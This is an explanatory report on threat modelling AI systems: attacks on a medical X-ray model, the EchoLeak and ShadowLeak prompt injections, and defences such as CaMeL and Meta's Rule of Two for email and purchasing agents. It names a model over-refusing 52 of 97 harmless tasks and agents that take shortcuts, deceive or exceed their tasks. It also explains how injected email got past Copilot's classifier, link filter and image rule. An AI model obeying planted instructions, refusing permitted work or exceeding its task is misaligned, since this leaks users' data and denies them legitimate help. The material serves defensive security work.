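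| | Evasion | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | The hospital network between the X-ray machine and the server | A website account and a copy of someone's X-ray |
| Harm to the patient | A collapsed lung waits in the ordinary queue | Someone learns that the patient attended an HIV clinic |
| Main controls | The X-ray machine signs each image digitally, and the server rejects altered or old ones | The website hides the score and limits uploads, and the company adds noise during training |
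| Test | Testers alter and replay images, then attack the model with the signature check turned off | The company attacks its own model, using patients it knows were or were not in the training data |
| Residual risk | Someone who controls the X-ray machine can alter an image before it is signed | Someone who copies the model from a hospital server can query it without limits |

### How evasion works

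An evasion attack combines many changes that are each too small to notice. Suppose a simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 50,000 pixels by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, and the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, or 1% of the brightness scale, in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.5. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.4. Real imaging models are more complicated, but an attacker who has the parameters can calculate the best direction for each pixel and repeat the process in small steps.

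*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung et al., 2018) describes attacks on a model that detected collapsed lungs. The model was right about 95% of the time on ordinary X-rays and never on images altered using knowledge of its parameters. When the researchers prepared the images on a substitute model they had trained, accuracy was still only about 15%, so keeping the parameters secret is a weak defence. The result comes from an older model in a laboratory, so it gives the company a reason to test its own product but doesn't estimate that product's failure rate.

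Under CVSS, the company might score the attack at 0.62 for coming from a neighbouring network, 0.44 for high complexity, 0.85 for needing no privileges and 0.85 for needing no help from a user, which gives an exploitability score of 1.6. If the images are signed, the attacker needs administrator rights on the X-ray machine, which lowers the privileges factor to 0.27 and the exploitability score to 0.5.

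The signature has to cover the patient's number and the time as well as the image. Otherwise an attacker could replay a healthy patient's correctly signed X-ray under someone else's name. The server should send rejected images straight to a radiologist, because discarding them would let an attacker delay a diagnosis just by damaging the file.

A deadline works better than relying on radiologists to spot manipulated images, because they miss many of them. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), five radiologists individually recognised between 29% and 71% of the manipulated mammograms. If a radiologist reads every X-ray within an hour, whatever its score, a successful attack delays the diagnosis by at most an hour. That may still be too long for some patients, so the company has to state the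 delay as part of the residual risk.

The test with the signature check turned off shows what happens if that control fails. The company should decide beforehand how many missed cases it will accept. Training the model on manipulated images can reduce missed cases, but often makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

### Model inversion and membership inference

In model inversion, an attacker starts with a blank or random image and keeps changing it to raise the model's score for a chosen category, until the image resembles what the model learned about that category. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used this attack in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015) to recover recognisable faces from a face-recognition model in which each category was one person. The X-ray reader's "collapsed lung" category covers many patients,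 so the same attack would probably produce a blurred mixture of their X-rays. The company can reasonably rank this threat below membership inference, as long as it records why.

Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. An attacker who has someone's X-ray trains several imitation models, some with that image and some without. The attacker then uploads the image to the website and checks which group's scores the website's score resembles. An insurer that has old X-rays but no diagnoses could try this.

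In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Carlini, Chien and colleagues tested such an attack on a model trained on small everyday photographs. It identified 8.4% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. If the same rates applied to the X-ray reader and the insurer tested 100,000 people, including all 1,000 clinic patients, it would correctly flag 84 patients and wrongly flag 99 other people. A flagged person would have about a 46% chance of having attended the clinic, compared with 1% before the attack. The 99 people wrongly flagged could suffer too, because the insurer might treat them as patients.

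Hiding the score makes the attack harder, but some versions need only the final answer. Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee. The company limits how much any single image can influence training and adds random noise. A parameter, ε (epsilon), sets how much can leak. Apart from a small allowance, the share of training images an attacker finds is at most e^ε times the share of other images they wrongly flag. With ε = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker can find at most about 0.74%, or 7 of the 1,000 patients if each has one image in the data. With ε = 8, the ceiling is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-alarm rate.

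Much weaker differential privacy settings can be enough to protect against inversion. *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) found that very large values of ε prevented the reconstruction of training images with almost no loss of accuracy. A manufacturer relying on this finding would still need separate evidence on membership inference.

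Stronger privacy can also harm patients, because the added noise may cause the model to miss collapsed lungs. The FDA asks manufacturers to make sure a control for one kind of risk doesn't create another, so the company should measure missed cases at each value of ε before choosing one. The agency's definition of patient harm covers only damage to health, although confidentiality is one of its security objectives. A reviewer might therefore worry more about the missed cases than about the HIV patients' privacy. The company should give the privacy threat its own impact score so that it isn't left out of the safety assessment.

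### When the model changes

Retraining the X-ray reader can change the results of both attack tests. Yet the FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. For such a change, it accepts a much shorter submission that need not repeat the threat model.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can change an approved device without a new submission if the changes follow a plan agreed in advance and the device remains safe and effective. This lets hospitals get better models sooner, but a retrained model could reach them without a reviewer seeing the results of new evasion tests. A manufacturer can address this by including those tests in the plan and not releasing any version that fails them.

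### Refusals, delays and the burden of proof

Outsiders cannot tell how many devices the FDA has rejected over cybersecurity, because it publishes only the 510(k) submissions it clears. Until October 2023, the agency generally did not refuse submissions solely for missing the information required by section 524B. According to Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, missing statutory information can now put a submission on hold during technical screening, while reviewers usually raise other gaps later. The company has a commercial interest in making the process sound demanding, but its distinction follows the law, since omitting the software inventory breaches section 524B, while a thin threat model leads to questions from reviewers.

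Manufacturers have objected to the scope of the draft AI guidance. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports 48 submissions by the time comments closed in April 2025. Some questioned whether the guidance should cover all AI or only advanced types. The FDA can address this question in the final version.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance already partly addresses concerns about the amount of work. A simple thermometer with no connections needs only a limited analysis, while one connected to a network or controlling a treatment needs more. Manufacturers can refer to existing documents instead of rewriting them, and a single diagram may serve several purposes. This is sensible, but the amount of documentation depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. A company that overlooks a threat will rate its device as less risky and send the reviewer less material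 that could reveal the mistake.

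## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a data leak through email, and a worked analysis

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions and drafts documents using the emails and files its user can open. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send Copilot text, so it is easier to reach than an X-ray, which an attacker can alter only after getting into a hospital's network. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could extract confidential data from Copilot by sending a single email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

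### How EchoLeak worked

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the victim's company and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee who sometimes uses it. The attack takes four steps.

1. The attacker sends an email that reads like ordinary business text but contains instructions for the model.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents.
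3. The model follows the instructions. Its answer includes the web address of an image, and the address contains confidential data.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which delivers the data to the attacker's server.

The employee does not have to click on anything, so researchers call this a "zero-click" attack.

Microsoft had three safeguards: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that blocked images from unapproved sites. Aim Labs worded the email so that the classifier missed it, used a link format that the filter did not recognise, and sent the image request through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses. All three depended on Microsoft having anticipated the attacker's exact route. The design itself allowed a stranger's text to reach a model that had access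 to private files and a way to contact the internet.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the CVSS scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both recorded that the attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user, so they probably disagreed about how much damage the flaw could cause. A company that copies these scores into its threat register should note who assigned them.

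Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. The flaw became public on 11 June. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported that Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, and Reddy and Gujral also report no evidence of real attacks. This is plausible, because Aim Labs kept the flaw private until Microsoft had fixed it. But customers would have struggled to check, because a successful attack looked to the employee like an answer with a broken image.

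A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack sent the stolen data from the service's servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might not have noticed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says the researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it succeeded every time in repeated tests.

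### Direct and indirect prompt injection

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim. In a direct injection the user is the attacker, for example a customer who tricks a car dealer's chatbot into offering a huge discount.

An analyst can tell which kind of injection matters more by asking what the user could gain. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an email assistant has the same access as its user, so the user gains nothing by tricking it. Outsiders have much more to gain. For a shop's chatbot that reads only the shop's own documents, direct injection is the bigger concern. Some attacks combine the two, as when an attacker persuades a user to paste text from a website into the assistant.

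*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's NCSC, argues that language models may never get a fix for prompt injection equivalent to the one for SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field. Parameterised queries prevent the attack by separating commands from data, so security engineers may expect a permanent fix for prompt injection too. But a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text is an instruction or data. Marking outside text as data makes an attack less likely to work but does not rule it out.

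David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk from a language model. Designers should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and then restrict those tools with conventional software. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model. His argument concerns current models, and he does not claim to have proved that a complete fix is impossible.

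### An assistant for a law firm

In this worked analysis, an invented law firm with 300 employees rents a language model over the internet and builds an email assistant on it. The assistant searches mail, calendars and case files, answers questions, sends emails and tidies mailboxes. The firm's security team first describes how data moves through the system.

1. Clients, courts, opponents and strangers send emails and invitations, which the mail server puts in a lawyer's mailbox or calendar.
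2. The lawyer types a request into a chat window.
3. A control program searches the mailbox, calendar and case files, and combines the results with the request in a single prompt.
4. The program sends the prompt to the supplier's model, which returns an answer or a request to use a tool.
5. The program runs the tool, for instance to send an email or delete a message.
6. The chat window displays the answer and loads any images in it.

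The team draws one trust boundary where outside mail enters the firm and another where prompts leave for the supplier. It draws a third around the model's answers and tool requests, because the control program can put a stranger's email in the same prompt as the case files, and the model's output then deserves no more trust than that email. A conventional diagram might leave out the third boundary and treat everything in the mailbox as the lawyer's own data.

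In EchoLeak, the data got out through the chat window. This route is easier to overlook than tool requests, because displaying an answer does not look like sending data anywhere.

The main assets are the clients' documents, the lawyers' ability to write in their own names, and the completeness of their mailboxes. A missing email can cause a lawyer to miss a court deadline and lose a case. If the firm logs full prompts and answers to help detect attacks, as David C suggests, the log becomes an asset too, because it contains extracts from case files.

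The team lists four threat actors by their access and aims:

- An opponent in a lawsuit knows the case, has good reasons to write to the lawyers, and wants to learn their strategy.
- A criminal sends thousands of generic emails in the hope of stealing data or redirecting a payment.
- An intruder who has taken over a client's email account writes from an address the firm trusts.
- An employee wants to read files from a case they do not work on.

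Of these, only the employee would use direct injection. The control program searches with each employee's permissions, so the model never receives a file the employee couldn't already open. The register covers the other threats. Its ratings are illustrative, and each is likelihood multiplied by impact.

| Threat | Before | Decision | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant put case details in an image address | 4 × 5 = 20 | Remove the feature: the window shows plain text, without images or outside links | 1 × 5 = 5 |
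| The assistant emails case documents to an outsider | 4 × 5 = 20 | Reduce: the assistant only drafts, and the lawyer checks the recipients, text and attachments | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| The assistant asks a colleague, in the lawyer's name, to approve a payment | 3 × 4 = 12 | Reduce: the lawyer approves internal messages too | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| The assistant deletes or hides an email about a court deadline | 3 × 5 = 15 | Remove the feature: the assistant can no longer delete or move messages | 1 × 5 = 5 |
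| A summary omits or distorts something in an email | 4 × 3 = 12 | Reduce, then accept: the window shows the original beside the summary, and a partner signs for the remaining risk | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| An intruder at the supplier reads stored prompts | 2 × 5 = 10 | Reduce and transfer: the supplier agrees to delete prompts within a day and to pay for any breach | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The likelihood scores for the email attacks are high because an attacker needs to send only one email to make an attempt. The firm has no past incidents from which to estimate likelihood.

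Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against letting an email assistant send internal messages without approval. Even if no data leaves the firm, an attacker could do harm by having the assistant ask a colleague to approve something or ignore a security alert.

The risk that the assistant emails documents to an outsider still has the highest score after the controls are applied. A lawyer who approves 40 drafts a day will probably approve some without reading them properly. Even a careful lawyer can miss data encoded in invisible characters, so the control program should remove those characters.

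Checking the recipient doesn't help when the lawyer is replying to the attacker. Hidden instructions in an opponent's email may cause the draft to reveal the firm's strategy, and the check would still pass because the opponent's address is the correct one for the reply. The team therefore adds a rule that when the assistant drafts a reply to an outsider, the control program gives the model only the correspondence with that person and any documents the lawyer has selected. David C similarly recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person.

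The rule makes the assistant less useful, because a lawyer can no longer ask it to find whatever information a client wants and put it in a reply. The firm could relax the rule for clients, but then an attacker who broke into a client's account could exploit the exception.

The team tests the design by putting emails with harmless instructions in a trial mailbox and checking whether any data leaves the system. It runs the test with all detection filters turned off to see whether the other controls work without them.

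### Why a filter is a weak main control

None of the decisions in the register relies mainly on a filter that detects malicious emails. If a filter misses 1% of independent attempts, the probability that at least one of 500 gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, by the earlier formula for repeated attacks. The table gives illustrative figures for better filters and other numbers of attempts.

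| Share of attempts the filter misses | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

If the firm buys a filter that misses a tenth as many attacks, the attacker can cancel out the improvement by sending ten times as many emails. The better filter may be expensive, but the extra emails cost almost nothing. For this reason, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls 99% detection a failing grade.

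The calculation overstates the danger from 500 identical emails, because if one fails, the others probably will too. But an attacker can change the wording after each failure, or buy the same filter and test emails on it privately, so that the first email the firm receives already works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 recently published defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported near-zero attack success for the majority.

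A filter is still worth having as an additional control. It can stop crude mass mailings, and a blocked email can alert the firm to an attacker who is still practising. But the firm should treat any reduction in likelihood as temporary and should not lower the impact score because of a filter.

### Removing one of three ingredients

Willison (2025) blamed EchoLeak on a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A designer can prevent data theft that relies on this combination by removing any one of the three. The law firm needs its assistant to read both case files and outside email, so the firm has to remove the assistant's ways of sending data out.

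Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise it. Meta's rule covers more than the lethal trifecta, because C includes changes as well as communication. An assistant that deletes an email about a court deadline has changed the mailbox without sending any data out.

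Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant, and the law firm could adapt the same three options. It could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, but that would exclude mail from most opponents and would not stop someone who had broken into a client's account. It could take away the assistant's access to private data, but an assistant without case files would be little use to a lawyer. The third option, which the register follows, is to keep both untrusted mail (A) and private data (B) and have a person approve each message before it is sent.

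Meta also permits an agent to change properties during a session. For example, an agent could search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It must not regain that ability afterwards, because instructions from a web page could still be in its context and could make it send the files out.

Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as false statements in an answer, and that a user may approve a warning without thinking. The distorted summary in the law firm's register is one threat that remains even when the design follows the rule.

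### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer more detailed designs for separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The table applies their six patterns to the law firm.

| Pattern | How it works | Example at the law firm | What can still go wrong |
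|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | "When is my next hearing?" starts a fixed calendar search | The assistant cannot summarise or interpret what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses all its tool calls before it reads any outside data | It plans to read today's calendar and email it to a partner | A malicious invitation can change the text of the email |
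| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | It finds the invoices among 500 attachments | A malicious file can pass itself off as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads that text but has no tools | The second model extracts a client's address, and the first uses it without seeing it | The second model may return the attacker's address |
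| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | The program reads a calendar, formats it and emails it | Outside data can still change the content of the email |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes the answer | A chatbot for clients looks up a fee, then answers without the client's original message | Instructions in the retrieved data remain |

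Each pattern protects the firm by preventing the assistant from doing certain tasks. The restriction matters little when a lawyer asks it to send a schedule to a partner, because the steps are clear from the start. It matters more for a request such as "deal with whatever this client needs", because the assistant must read the client's email before it can select its tools. A team can choose a different pattern for each task and leave tasks that fit no pattern to people.

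### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code patterns with checks on where data came from. Suppose a lawyer writes: "Find the client's address in her last email and send her the time of tomorrow's hearing."

1. A privileged model sees only the lawyer's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. The program fetches the email and gives it to a quarantined model, which extracts the address but cannot use tools.
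3. The software that runs the program labels the address as coming from an outside email. Anything derived from the address keeps this label.
4. Before sending, the software checks a policy written in advance. If the address is on the firm's list of known clients, the message goes out. Otherwise the lawyer has to approve it.

Hidden instructions in the email can't add a new step because the privileged model never reads them. They can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which is a weakness of the plain dual-LLM pattern, but the policy check should catch this.

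The checks depend on good policies, which someone has to write and maintain. They also assess each tool call only just before it runs, so a long task may fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it starts. This check can also enforce rules about order, such as getting approval before taking a computer offline, but it may reject some safe plans.

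Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a program starts with a marker set to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a secret account balance is low. CaMeL labels the marker as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the marker stays "rich" and unlabelled, so the program can reveal that the customer is rich. Garby and colleagues have a rival system with mathematically proven guarantees, but other engineers can check the specific flaw they describe.

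CaMeL also prevents agents from completing some legitimate tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegated work to others. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This loss may therefore shrink as models get better at planning.

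These figures understate the drawbacks of full protection, because the researchers ran CaMeL without any data policies. The agents' plans were protected, but nothing checked the recipient's address. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policy checks halved the share of a set of banking tasks that CaMeL completed. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent on a typical task.

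A low attack success rate means little without the task completion rate. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against a simpler defence that limits which tools an agent can use, but that the agent completed only 25% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% when undefended. An integrator should therefore ask a supplier for both figures, measured on tasks similar to the integrator's.

The law firm's lawyers already read every draft, so CaMeL would give the firm only modest extra protection. It would be more valuable to a company that wants its assistant to send routine messages unattended, if that company can write reliable policies and tolerate more failed tasks.

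Connecting several protected agents can also create a new weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, all protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. They fixed this by passing instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. An integrator therefore has to analyse the connections between agents, even if each supplier has secured its own agent.

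### Models that resist injection

Developers have also made models harder to trick. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of five models without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and never against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the test resembled an attack.

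Training a model to resist injection can help where a system-level control does not. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL's checks on agents that run commands on a computer, and the attack rate barely changed. Of the extra defences tested, only a model trained this way gave a measurable improvement. The result does not apply to the full CaMeL system, but it is a reason to test a control in the product before relying on it.

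The other controls are still necessary despite GPT-5.5's perfect score. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the score may reflect the particular attacks they used, because large-scale tests with adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model tested. Even for those attacks, zero successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

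The companies that build these models do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Meta called it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" in October 2025, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper by Nasr and colleagues. If the law firm switches to a more resistant model and tests it on its own mail, it can then lower some likelihood scores, but it should keep the plain-text window and the approval of drafts.

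## A purchasing agent: from threats to security controls

A lawyer sends the messages that the law firm's assistant drafts, but other organisations let an agent take the last step itself. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that uses the example of a purchasing agent to illustrate the danger.

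In the agencies' scenario, an organisation lets a purchasing agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's decisions without checking them. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses and gains all of that agent's rights. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

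The agencies do not say what the tool does. In the worked version below, it is a tracker that looks up delivery dates, used by the agent of an invented manufacturer that receives 400 supplier invoices a month. An attacker wants the tracker because of what it is connected to, though few teams would put it high on a list of assets, since delivery dates are hardly secret.

### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem from the previous case is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original example. Users of a shared computer ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the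 billing file. That user wasn't allowed to change the file, but the computer checked only the compiler's permissions, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

An attacker who controls the delivery tracker can use the purchasing agent's rights in two ways:

- The attacker steals the agent's login. If the tracker runs on the same machine and can read the agent's access token, the attacker copies the token and sends commands to the finance system directly. The agent plays no part in this.
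- The attacker persuades the agent. The tracker returns a delivery date along with a sentence saying that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent treats the sentence as an instruction, which makes this an indirect prompt injection, and changes the account itself.

Only the second attack involves a confused deputy. The agencies' short account contains elements of both attacks, but a team should list them separately in its register because they need different controls. Giving the agent a new login stops the first attack but not the second.

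An employee can exploit a confused deputy too. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent installs software updates and can write to almost any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. An agent may accept a request in any text it reads, whereas Hardy's compiler accepted requests only in a few fixed fields, so engineers could check each one.

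### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups. The last column of the table applies them to the manufacturer.

| Group | What it covers | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive permissions, stolen or shared identities | It can rewrite contracts, although it only needs to read them |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, permissions checked once, poor separation between systems | Nobody has reviewed its access since installation |
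| Behaviour | Shortcuts, deception, unexpected abilities, manipulation by attackers | Told to process invoices faster, it skips the comparison with the order |
| Structure | Failures that spread between agents, malicious tools, overloaded resources | The accounting agent pays whatever it approves |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions, scattered logs, actions that nobody can reproduce | The log shows an approval but not the tracker's reply that prompted it |

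The five groups overlap. The agencies present the purchasing scenario as a privilege risk, but it also involves a compromised component, permissions that were checked only once, and a misleading log. They classify the deleted firewall logs as a behaviour risk, although the agent there misuses its privileges on someone else's behalf in much the same way. A team will learn more by checking each component against all five groups than by debating which group a threat belongs to.

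Two groups, behaviour and accountability, include risks that don't require an attacker. An agent can exceed its task without being attacked, which the agencies treat as a behaviour risk. Accountability concerns tracing what happened afterwards. If several agents each make part of a decision, the manufacturer may be unable to work out which one caused a wrong payment, and therefore what to fix. STRIDE's closest category is repudiation, which concerns denying an action rather than leaving a confusing record of it.

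### What the integrator can see

The agencies discuss threat modelling mainly in their chapter on deployment, which they address to vendors and operators. But an appendix also lists it under development, and developers are supposed to use threat models when they choose what to test. Deployment is still a sensible place for the main analysis of the purchasing agent, because most of the facts that determine how much damage an attacker can do arise at the manufacturer.

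The developer of the underlying model can test how often the model follows instructions hidden in a tool's reply, but cannot know that the manufacturer's tracker shares a login with the agent, that the accounting agent pays without a second check, or that the finance system lets the agent change a supplier's bank details. The manufacturer can find all of this by drawing a data-flow diagram and reading its permission settings. It also knows what a wrong payment would cost and which suppliers it cannot do without.

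The manufacturer lacks some information too. It can't inspect the model's training, and it may not know who at the tracker's supplier can change the code. It has to ask for that information, preferably before it signs the contract. If it waits until installation to analyse the threats, it may find that the agent can't give each tool a separate login. A first analysis before the purchase, using only a rough diagram, would show which features to demand.

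### Four threats and their controls

The agent has more permissions than its job requires, so the manufacturer lists the actions needed for purchasing: reading orders and contracts, proposing payments, and emailing suppliers already on file. It removes all other permissions, including the right to change bank details. A central program then checks every call the agent makes. Before a payment, it compares the amount with the order, the account with the one on file, and the delivery with the warehouse's record. The agencies warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

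A limit on single payments is not enough. If the agent may pay up to €5,000 at a time, an attacker who wants €60,000 needs 12 payments, which the agent can make in seconds. Adding a limit of €10,000 a day would spread the theft over six days and give the finance department some chance of noticing. Checking invoices against orders reduces the threat but does not eliminate it, because an attacker could still submit false invoices that match real orders.

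The shared login is a second threat, because the finance system can't distinguish the agent from its tracker. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of them, and refusing unregistered keys. The manufacturer extends this to tools by giving the tracker a key that works only for looking up deliveries, so stealing that key gives an attacker no access to the finance system. The logs now also show which component made each call.

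A separate identity doesn't prevent a confused-deputy attack, because when the tracker's reply leads the agent to pay someone, the request still carries the agent's genuine key. The central program therefore also has to record where each request came from and refuse any payment based only on text from a tool.

Even with narrow permissions, the agent may propose a fraudulent payment, so the manufacturer requires human approval for some payments. The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest classifying actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. The manufacturer chooses payments above €5,000 and any payment to a new supplier or a recently changed account. In an ordinary month, this covers 40 of the 400 invoices.

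The employee who approves a payment needs evidence that does not come from the agent. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, an attacker who controls the agent also controls what the employee reads, so the manufacturer displays the original order and contract. If the payment account has changed, the employee phones the supplier using a number from the old contract. The agencies also suggest letting several agents jointly approve actions of moderate importance, but this offers weak protection if they all get their delivery dates from the same tracker.

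Finally, the tracker itself may be malicious. The agencies recommend that the organisation keep a list of approved tools and versions and check it regularly. This prevents "squatting", where an attacker publishes a harmful tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. The list also helps because agents choose tools by their descriptions and more often pick those described persuasively. For the same reason, the agencies advise a standard format for descriptions that leaves out persuasive language.

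In the scenario, though, the compromised tool was already part of the agent's workflow and would probably have been on the list. Keeping the tool at an approved version helps if the attacker distributes a harmful update, because the manufacturer can examine the update before approving it. But if the tracker runs on its supplier's server, its behaviour can change without a new version, so the manufacturer also restricts the reply to an order number and a date. A sentence about a bank account doesn't fit into a date field, so the software discards it. The tracker can still return a false date, so a payment shouldn't depend on the tracker alone.

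### Matching the controls to US catalogues

US government bodies usually identify security controls by their numbers in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. AC-6, for example, is least privilege, which means giving each user and program only the access its task requires. NIST is writing overlays for AI. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular technology or use, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. NIST plans to cover both single agents and groups of agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* had no draft for either on 20 October 2026. NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

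The only overlay text so far is NIST (2026), an outline for predictive AI. Its examples are a system that forecasts machine failures and one that screens job applicants. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, so the series seems to be running late. The volume on agents comes last, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

The US Defense Department already has a guide, DoD (2025), to adapting its security controls to AI. It covers any AI system the department uses or operates. The department draws on NIST's catalogue, so its control numbers match NIST's. The table uses the outline for predictive AI and DoD's list for systems in use.

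| Control for the purchasing agent | NIST's outline | DoD's list | What the manufacturer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, checked at each call | AC-6, least privilege; AC-3, access enforcement | AC-6 and AC-3 | Which actions the job needs, and what each check compares |
| A separate identity for each agent | Part of the text on AC-6 | IA-9, identification of services | Whether tools and temporary sub-agents need their own identities |
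| Human approval of payments | No close match | AC-5, separation of duties | Which payments, and what the approver sees |
| An approved list of tools | SR-4 and SR-11, origin and authenticity of components | CM-7(5), authorised software | How to treat a tool that runs on someone else's server |

NIST may still consider a control necessary where the second column has a gap, because the outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented NIST's standard controls for systems of moderate impact, and adds only what predictive AI requires. The manufacturer has to check that this assumption holds and consider whether "moderate" is the right level for a system that can empty a bank account.

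Anyone can look up least privilege and write AC-6 in the register, but someone still has to decide whether the agent needs to read ten-year-old contracts. Separation of duties is even easier to satisfy on paper. The manufacturer could have one agent propose each payment and a second agent approve it, but both might rely on the same false delivery date, so someone has to decide that the second party must be a person.

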